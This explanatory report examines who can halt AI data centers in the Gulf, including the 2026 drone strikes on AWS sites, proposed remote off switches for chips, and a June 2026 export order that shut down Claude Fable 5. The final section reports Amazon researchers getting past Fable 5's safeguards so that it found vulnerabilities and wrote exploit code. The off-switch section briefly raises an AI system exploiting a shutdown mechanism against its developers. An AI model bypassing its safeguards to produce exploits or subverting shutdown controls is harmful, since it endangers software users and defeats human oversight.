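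The biggest planned site is a complex in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, the equivalent of more than two Hoover Dams. The UAE's leaders unveiled the plan in May 2025 during a visit by President Trump. The main Emirati company is G42, whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, but it still had not signed a lease in September 2026, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Saudi Arabia is building through Humain, a state-owned AI company chaired by the crown prince.

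### Who can stop a site in the Gulf

| Party | How it can stop a site | What it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Cut the power, withdraw permits or send in the police | The building and chips; the model only if it can decrypt it |
| US government | Refuse licences for chips and parts, or order American operators to stop work | Data, through orders to American operators |
| American operator | Suspend accounts or switch off machines from abroad | Whatever its control plane and encryption keys allow |
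| Network carriers | Disconnect the site from outside users | Nothing readable if the traffic is encrypted |
| Armed enemy | Destroy the site or its power supply | Nothing, unless its troops occupy the building |

The American veto rests first on export licences for chips. In late 2024 the newsletter Transformer cited a report that Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some components for its deal with G42. A year later Washington approved exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, on condition that the two companies met strict security and reporting requirements, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*.

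Refusing a licence limits how fast a site can grow, much as Abbott's pause did in Texas. Washington would probably have to act through the company that operates the chips to stop those that have already arrived, unless the exporter can disable them remotely. The host could also buy elsewhere. China's chips are less advanced, but CSIS notes that Beijing doesn't control their export as tightly.

The table applies when the operator is American. If Humain, a Saudi state company, owns the chips and runs the control plane, the state already has much of the power that another host would have to seize. An American developer renting those machines would depend on its own encryption and on Washington's influence over the next chip shipment.

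### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed all of this late the next day, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery.

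*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments. Both the drone strikes and the emergency response contributed to the outages. The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out damaged more equipment. The fire department also shut off the electricity, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The shutoff was a sensible safety measure, but it shows how easily a host state can stop a data center. Backup generators protect a site in Texas if the utility diverts its electricity to other customers, but they can't protect a site from officials who can order the generators off too.

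AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that one zone can back up another after a fire or a local power failure. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes disabled two of them, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers were responsible for keeping any copies further away.

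The zones work well as backups only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

or about one year in 3,400. If there is also a 1% chance of an attack that hits two zones together, the risk rises to roughly one year in 100. These numbers are invented, but they explain why a system that copes well with ordinary accidents can fail against somebody who chooses the targets.

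AWS reported another disruption in Bahrain later in March. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) says the company blamed nearby drones but did not confirm direct damage to its buildings. In April, AWS lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, and the whole region became unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* attributes later damage in Bahrain to cruise missiles, but it dates that attack "months later", which is hard to reconcile with an outage in April.

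By then most customers in Bahrain had moved, because AWS had started advising them to leave after the first attack. Those who stayed lost data as well as access. On 15 September AWS announced that it had tried every option for recovering the remaining data in Bahrain and had failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It had also given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the data loss in both countries as permanent.

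More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had restored only five services at each location, and more than 130 remained disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Iran had no contract with Amazon, no claim on its property and no authority over its staff. It exercised only veto power, since it obtained no data or computing power, and Amazon had no legal means to stop it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the related point that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety.

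An attacker's veto can also do lasting harm that a utility's usually doesn't. Stored files normally survive a power cut, but if a missile destroys the only copy of a half-trained model, the developer has to start again.

The AWS sites were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit and more expensive to lose. At the Wall Street Journal's figure of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, the full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi complex would cost at least $250 billion. A developer could cheaply back up its finished models on another continent, but it couldn't keep a spare data center of that size.

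### The disputed attack on Oracle

The evidence for an attack on Oracle is much weaker. On 2 April Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and "destroyed" an Amazon one in Bahrain. IntelliNews could not verify either claim (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). NDTV reported that Dubai's government media office called the Oracle report fake news (*Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes*).

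Two days later the same office acknowledged that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on the front of an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) describes limited damage to a building that houses Oracle's office, and no injuries. There is no good evidence that Iran hit an Oracle data center or stopped one from working.

Both governments had reasons to mislead. Iran wanted American companies to fear its reach, and Dubai wanted them to stay. AWS's account of its losses is more credible because the company was admitting a failure that its customers could check.

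Iran has also threatened sites that it has not attacked. W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* describes a video showing images of the Abu Dhabi complex under construction. The Revolutionary Guard said that Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Oracle were partly responsible for the attacks on Iran.

A threat like this can act as a veto over construction if it frightens off tenants or lenders. The internet analyst Doug Madory compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." OpenAI's unsigned lease is consistent with this, although OpenAI has not said why it hasn't signed. But Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft's 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi is under construction.

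The threat of attack could deprive the UAE of its main advantage, how quickly it can build data centers. Before accounting for the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data center there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, the shortest time of the ten countries they modeled. A delay of a year and a half would move the UAE from first to fourth in their ranking. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing drone defenses near the sites. Both would raise costs, and Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

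### Cut cables and diverted traffic

Network carriers have a weaker veto than a host state or an attacker, because internet traffic can usually take another route. Many of the cables between Asia and Europe pass through the Bab al-Mandab, the narrow strait between Yemen and the Horn of Africa. According to CSIS, four cables in the Red Sea broke in 2024, disrupting roughly a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Some people accused Yemen's Houthi movement of cutting them, which the Houthis denied. Ships also break cables accidentally by dragging their anchors.

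In September 2025 more cables failed near Jeddah, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, slowing internet connections in Pakistan, India and the UAE. Microsoft warned that Azure traffic through the Middle East would be slower, but kept the service running by rerouting the data.

The slowdown comes from distance and congestion. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a detour of 10,000 kilometers adds 50 milliseconds each way, or a tenth of a second to a round trip. Somebody waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Congestion can be much worse, because the remaining cables have to carry everybody's traffic.

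Rerouting is largely automatic. Internet routers advertise to neighbouring routers which destinations they can reach. When a cable fails, they withdraw the routes that used it, and their neighbours switch to any remaining routes. A dishonest carrier can abuse this system by advertising a route it shouldn't offer, which draws other people's traffic through its own equipment.

A carrier that captured a model in transit couldn't use it if the sender had encrypted it properly. The sender and receiver agree on a secret key without ever sending that key across the network, so the carrier can't decrypt the file. It can still see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, which is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described. From this, the carrier might infer that a developer had just moved a very large file to Abu Dhabi.

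The carrier could store the encrypted data and hope that a future computer can decrypt it. This is a serious worry for diplomatic messages, which may still be embarrassing in twenty years, but less so for an AI model, which newer models are likely to surpass long before then.

A Gulf state has more influence over its own connections than the number of cables suggests. The UAE government is the main owner of e&, one of the country's two big telecoms companies, so a single decision could be both the host state's refusal and the cable owner's. If the government told its carriers to disconnect a data center, a second cable run by the same companies would help little.

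### What a host state would get by seizing a site

If a Gulf state fell out with Washington and sent police to take over an American data center, it would get the building, the power equipment and the chips. It might have to install its own software and get the chips working together again, as a mining host would, but G42 and Humain presumably employ people who could do this.

The hardware would lose value gradually. The host could not easily buy spare parts from Nvidia, and it might have trouble running newer software without firmware updates. But most of the chips would keep working for years, and the host's bigger problem would be that everyone else kept buying better ones.

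Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the seized chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, while the leading AI companies double their computing power every year. After three years, about 86% of the chips would still work, but a cluster that once had as much computing power as a leading company would have only about 11% as much.

Eleven percent of a leading company's computing power would still be very useful to a state that couldn't get it any other way. The host could also sell the chips. Brookings points out that Nvidia's H100s and H200s are small enough to smuggle, while some other AI processors are much harder to steal.

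Whether the host also gets a model depends on how quickly it acts and who helps it. Without the keys, its best chance is to seize the machines while the model is running, but the operator's staff in America could shut them down remotely, probably before police arriving at the front gate could reach them.

A government that wanted the model would do better to copy it secretly and leave the data center running. It could pressure a few local technicians, who have the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require and perhaps administrative access too. The copy would be easy to remove because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Unit 8200's recordings, by comparison, filled thousands of terabytes.

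An open seizure would end the host's supply of American chips and frighten away every other tenant. Secret copying would also avoid these losses. A host state therefore has little reason to seize a data center just to get a model, unless its relations with Washington have already collapsed.

Some Gulf governments propose to reassure foreign customers with "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign government's or company's data under its own country's laws even though the machines are in the Gulf. CSIS thinks this could enable secure deployment abroad. The arrangement would make an honest host's obligations clearer. But the customer would still have to trust the host, which controls the police and is therefore the party best able to break the agreement.

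### Theft, leverage and the limits of hosting

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country does not automatically control the AI models that companies train on its soil. The chips and networking equipment come from foreign suppliers. Models also need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a version running in a local data center falls behind if its developer stops supporting it.

Others worry more about what a host, or somebody operating in its territory, could steal. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Transformer that companies would find it "significantly harder" to secure model weights abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at another American policy organisation, expected theft by China to become much easier, partly because US intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent it in other countries. He added that a host could also help China without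 stealing anything, by passing on the chips, renting them to Chinese companies over the internet or training models on China's behalf.

These arguments are compatible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a host's continuing control over a model that its developer still owns and updates, but a thief doesn't need continuing control. A stolen model stops improving, but it may be better than anything else the thief has, and a few months of use could be enough to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems.

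It is harder to say how likely theft is. Mahmood and Pilz gave short comments to a journalist in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals. Brookings lists theft of weights, sabotage and covert access as risks, but its paper is the first in a series and leaves their likelihood to later work. The Brookings project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centers. Neither piece cites a case in which a host state stole a model, but a skilled theft would leave little evidence.

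Sources agree more about host states' leverage. Brookings warns that if a large part of America's AI industry moved abroad, host states could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. Moving the data centers again would be slow and expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI compute to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage share could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

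The Abu Dhabi complex might qualify. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, so the complex's full 5 gigawatts would be less than 5% of the total.

But the comparison with oil overstates the host's power. An oil exporter that stops selling can leave the oil in the ground and sell it later, whereas a data center that stands idle for a month loses that month's computing for good while its chips get older. The host would also lose tax revenue and perhaps future tenants. CSIS also doubts that anybody could impose an oil-style embargo on compute, because control over it isn't concentrated in one place. Power over AI is split among the suppliers of chips, software, energy and data centers.

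Short of threatening a shutdown, a host state can tax the operator, inspect the site, require a local partner or insist that certain data stay in the country. Each demand is more credible because a company that has spent billions on a building can't easily leave. After the strikes, the UAE relaxed its rules and let some organisations move their data abroad. If it had refused, companies might have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving their data in a war zone.

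### Jurisdiction through the operator

An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi is subject to two governments, because international law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad.

Richardson and colleagues studied 775 projects to try to measure how often this happens. They found that American companies run 18% of the projects, but that these make up 48% of the investment value, so American companies tend to run the more expensive ones.

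To build the dataset, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They found projects in 123 countries, checked the sources by hand and recorded who funded, built, supplied and operated each one. A company counted as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied chips or money.

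This method finds publicised projects, so it probably misses secretive ones, especially in China. The wording of the question may also have favoured announcements involving well-known American companies. The search ended in 2024, so the results don't include the Gulf deals of 2025.

Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, which most projects don't disclose. A dollar can buy more computing in one project than in another, because a buyer of 100,000 chips may get a discount that a buyer of 1,000 doesn't, and construction costs vary between countries.

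The largest uncertainty is who operates the projects. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of them, which accounted for 36% of the investment value. Projects with American operators make up 48% of the total value if none of the unknown operators is American, and 84% if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of value is about 75%.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim authority over. They started with an outside estimate that 54% of it is on American soil and added the American-operated share of the rest:

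0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%.

For data centers with a reported AI purpose, the same method gives 80%. Both figures depend on the 54%, which is not specific to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2025, which puts three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in the United States and 14% in China. If American companies operate none of the clusters in China and 56% of those outside both countries, the American total is about 81%. The similar result is mildly reassuring, although it reuses the 56% for the foreign sites.

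The United States and the UAE can each halt an American-operated data center in the UAE, but neither can easily run it for long against the other's wishes. If Washington ordered the operator to suspend a customer in Abu Dhabi, the operator's engineers could do so from the United States through the control plane. The UAE could object, but would find it difficult to make the company start the machines again. The UAE could also cut the site's power, and Washington could not restore it.

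Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could become more important to American policy if other countries develop their own chips and export controls lose their effect. For now the two powers overlap. Every AI project in the dataset whose chips they could identify used American designs.

The table of parties that can stop a Gulf data center therefore overstates the number of independent decisions. The utility, the fire department, the police and the local carriers would probably all follow an order from the host government. The chip exporter and the American operator would both follow an order from Washington. Counting Iran, that makes about three. An operator from a third country might add a fourth, but such companies accounted for almost none of the investment in the 775 projects.

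## Proposals for remote off switches in chips and clusters

The United States can halt an American-run data center in the Gulf by ordering the operator to shut it down. That doesn't work if the operator is foreign and refuses, or if smugglers have taken the chips to China. Some lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed building controls into the chips that would keep working no matter who owned the hardware.

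### What Nvidia can stop today

Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that it recently stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip Washington allowed it to ship there. As in the Gulf, ending sales doesn't shut off the chips already installed.

Nvidia could also refuse to supply parts, repairs and software updates for installed chips. The effect would be slow, because a chip without updates works until it breaks or its owner needs software that requires an update. Refusing repairs would do more harm to chip factories. The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would require ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to get American permission before servicing restricted tools in China. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright.

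Disabling an installed chip remotely would be much faster, but Nvidia says it can't do this. It said so in August 2025, a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning" functions. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulators also claimed that American AI experts had revealed a way to shut the chips down remotely.

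Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips contain none of the three. Nvidia knows its designs best, but it wanted to keep selling in China, and outsiders would struggle to prove that such a complex chip has no hidden function. Reber objects to controls that disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", but he supports monitoring and update software that customers agree to use.

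Nvidia has since introduced software of that kind. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers monitor and locate their chips. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the software has no kill switch. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a small program on the customer's server collects basic information about the server and its GPUs and sends it to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. The customer can then use the results to show that it still has its chips.

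Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about half as many as Colossus 1 alone contains. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Nvidia does have commercial leverage, because cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to become official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

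Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia observe chips but not control them, which is closer to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect than to their chokepoint effect. A smuggler can avoid it by not installing the software, but a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment can't easily refuse it, so the customer's consent means less than it did when the software was optional. Such customers would also have trouble refusing a later version that did more than report.

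### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced AI chips before companies export them. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

The original bill also required the department to study measures beyond location verification, which doesn't stop a chip from working. These included ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean switching them off, slowing them down or changing what they do. The department would have to require any measure it found appropriate on exported chips within two years.

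The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July 2025, appears to drop that part of the study. It adds that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This wording does not bar the department from requiring a kill switch under some other power, or Nvidia from adding one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, therefore overstates the clause when it says that it forbids kill switches.

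The July draft also lists several ways to verify a chip's location. Auditors could visit the site, an American company that controls the chips could certify that it still had them all, or a trusted server could measure how quickly a chip answers a signal. The last method works because a signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, so a chip that answers faster must be within 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but couldn't make it seem closer, unless somebody extracted the chip's secret key and answered from a machine nearer the server.

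The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler who knew the date could bring the chips back for the audit.

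The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which suggests that at least some form of tracking is practical.

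On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. The bill had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little. She describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, not an off switch.

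Another 2025 proposal, from a US lawmaker, went further by including "boot restrictions" as well as location checks, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. A boot restriction stops a chip from starting up unless it meets some condition, so it is a kind of off switch.

### A shutdown duty for companies that run clusters

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given the off switch to the companies that run computing clusters rather than building it into the chips. When a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run such models.

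Large cloud companies can already do this. Microsoft disabled particular Israeli accounts without new equipment, so the bill would mainly have required such companies by law to keep an ability they now keep by commercial choice.

The duty could have had more effect at a site where the tenant runs its own software. A landlord with a single customer can comply by using a circuit breaker to cut the power, but one with several customers may need administrative access to stop only one of them, which would also give the landlord some commandeering power.

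Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a related scheme in which a cloud provider enforces limits but doesn't set them. For example, a developer planning a large-scale release might have to submit an audit before the provider supplied the computing power. Sastry and colleagues would prefer a regulator to make these decisions, because a provider earns money by granting access and may grant too much. Giving the decisions to a regulator would also help prevent a provider from cutting off a rival, but only if the provider couldn't act without the regulator.

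### Licences that expire and keys that several parties hold

Sastry and colleagues also describe controls inside the chip. They call these ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

In one design, a small secure processor on the chip holds a digital licence. A regulator periodically renews the licence and the chip maker administers it. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops.

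A smuggler could defeat an ordinary kill switch by disconnecting the chip from the internet, so that the command to stop never arrived. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence would stop anyway, because disconnecting it also blocks the renewals. With a 30-day licence, a thief might get nearly a month's use from a chip. A one-day licence would cut that to a day, but if the licensing service failed for longer than a day, every chip that relied on it would stop, including those of honest owners.

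Another design gives several parties control of what Sastry and colleagues call the "start switch". A developer would describe a planned training run to the other key holders, who might include a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. If they approved, each would sign the workload with its own cryptographic key. The chips would check the signatures and start the run only if all were present. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard, the permissive action link, which requires more than one authorised person to unlock the weapon.

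Requiring every signature makes a dangerous run hard to start, but it also lets any one party block a harmless run. Engineers could require only some of the signatures. Suppose each of three hypothetical key holders independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless run and a 5% chance of approving a dangerous one. Requiring all three signatures would block about 14% of harmless runs and allow about 0.01% of dangerous ones. Requiring any two would reduce the share of harmless runs blocked to about 0.7%, but raise the share of dangerous runs allowed to about 0.7%.

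| Signatures needed | Chance of blocking a harmless run | Chance of approving a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The middle row is misleading if two of the key holders answer to the same president, who could then supply both signatures. The key holders also need to know enough about the run to judge it, but a developer won't want to give outsiders its trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest studying zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

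They think this arrangement would spread power by stopping a single developer from imposing large risks on everyone else. But they think it would also concentrate power in the key holders, each of whom could obstruct an important technology and might demand concessions in return for its signature.

A cruder option is for the manufacturer to design chips that exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, and very slowly with the rest. Owners could run modest jobs but couldn't efficiently link thousands of chips to train a leading model. Because no one would hold a key to the limit, no one could use it to blackmail an owner later or lift it for a good project.

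### Stopping a chip or changing what it runs

Manufacturers usually protect a chip's firmware by having the chip accept only versions they have digitally signed. This keeps out intruders, but whoever controls the signing key can change the chip's rules. In the licensing scheme, firmware updates would also deliver policy changes. A party that can only withhold a licence has a veto, but one that can also install new firmware could exempt its friends from the licence or weaken the protections that hide a developer's model from the machine's operator.

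Control over firmware alone would not normally let Nvidia run its own jobs on somebody else's cluster. Nvidia would also have to install an update on machines that the customer or operator usually controls, then send work in and get results out without being stopped. An operator and a chip maker working together would find this much easier than either would alone, and a government that could give orders to both could make it happen with a single decision.

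Sharing the start switch doesn't prevent one party from starting a run alone unless the parties also share control of updates. If three regulators had to approve every training run but one company could replace the code that checks their signatures, that company could start a run without them. A manufacturer could build the check into the hardware so that no update could change it, but then the manufacturer couldn't fix a mistake in the check.

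| Mechanism | Who could use it | Must several agree? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, with the customer's software installed | No | Report on chips, not stop them |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, through companies | No | Find missing chips, not stop them |
| SB 1047's shutdown duty | The cluster's operator | No | Stop a customer's work, plus whatever else the operator's access allows |
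| On-chip licence | The regulator or the chip maker | No, either could withhold it | Stop or slow a chip, and change its rules if the same party controls updates |
| Multi-party approval | All the key holders | Yes to start, no to block | Keep a workload from starting |
| Fixed networking limit | Nobody after manufacture | No | Limit the size of a cluster |

### The arguments over a switch

Enforcement is the main argument for an off switch. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, accuses China's ruling party of repeatedly smuggling or diverting American chips. Location checks might reveal that 1,000 chips had reached China, but American inspectors couldn't collect them there. A licensing mechanism could stop the chips working. Sastry and colleagues add that controls on particular uses might replace some controls on whole countries,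 which also keep chips from harmless customers.

A licence would also make seizure less attractive. In the earlier example, a Gulf state that seized a site still had 86% of its chips working after three years. With a 30-day licence, it would have none working after the first month unless its engineers bypassed the licence check.

An off switch might help in an emergency too. If a dangerous model were running in ten companies' data centers, a regulator could in principle stop the chips in all of them without negotiating with each company. But the regulator would have to know which chips were running the model, or else stop a lot of other work. An off switch that relied on expiring licences might also act too slowly, since the chips would keep running until their licences expired.

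Nvidia argues that a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who stole control of it could use it. Sastry and colleagues share this concern and warn that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might also exploit the mechanism. A switch shared by many data centers would be especially dangerous for a company like Anthropic, which spreads its work among suppliers so that no single supplier can stop it. If those suppliers all used chips with the same licensing system, one attack could halt them all. Also using Google's or Amazon's own chips would reduce the risk, if those chips didn't depend on the same licensing office.

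Supporters can correctly reply that attackers already have a reason to steal a chip maker's firmware key, but a licence would give those attackers a ready-made way to stop working chips. Location checks are less dangerous, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even these would create weaknesses. At least one method in the July draft, the site audit, avoids the objection because it adds nothing to the chip.

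Nvidia compares remote off switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Clipper was designed to let the government read messages, so it is more like an update channel that could expose a customer's model than a licence that can only stop a chip. But its technical failure is relevant to both, because engineers may make mistakes in any special access they build into a chip, and those mistakes are hard to fix after millions of chips have shipped.

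The key holder might also abuse a switch that worked perfectly. A government could threaten a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, or refuse to renew a critic's licence. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any such scheme and adding legal safeguards. Requiring several parties to agree before *stopping* a chip would add protection but slow the switch in an emergency. Their start switch instead lets a single party prevent computing by refusing to approve it.

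A smuggler might be able to defeat an off switch that honest owners have to obey, because he would have the chip in his own workshop and could work on it for months. The TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from processors, though such attacks don't prove that a future licensing processor would fail. The switch could still be worthwhile if he had to repeat expensive work on every chip, but it would be much less useful if breaking one chip gave him a cheap way to break all the others.

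Foreign buyers might not trust a chip that Washington could turn off. Such suspicion arises easily. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any such function. Supporters of the Chip Security Act instead expect better security to increase foreign sales, by making Washington willing to approve larger exports. They may be right about location checks, which are little burden to an honest buyer. A buyer planning a data center to last many years would have more reason to worry about a licence that a later president could decline to renew.

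If enough buyers chose Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose both the switch and the slower power it now gets from controlling sales and repairs. In case this happened, the July draft would have required the Commerce Department to assess foreign competition every year, and let it waive the Act's requirements if foreign chips had undermined them and a broader export rule had failed to help.

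## The June 2026 export order that shut down Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government halted two of the world's most capable AI models without any off switch in the chips. The Commerce Department wrote to their developer, Anthropic, and forbade it to give foreigners access without a licence. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everybody, though the data centers kept running.

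### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

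At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners working in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

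Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models running, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government then relaxed the order in two steps.

| Model | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | No customers | No customers | General public, with a stricter classifier |
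| Mythos 5 | A small group of partners | No customers | US organisations the government had approved | The same organisations, with others to follow in coordination with the government |

### Amazon's discovery and the 90-minute deadline

Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers found the bypass. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

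Accounts differ on how the news reached the government. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, sources familiar with Amazon said that the company promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. But a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

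Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, also sells access to Claude through its own cloud, so it lost business in the shutdown too. It could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own platform, but the information it passed on helped bring about a halt on every platform.

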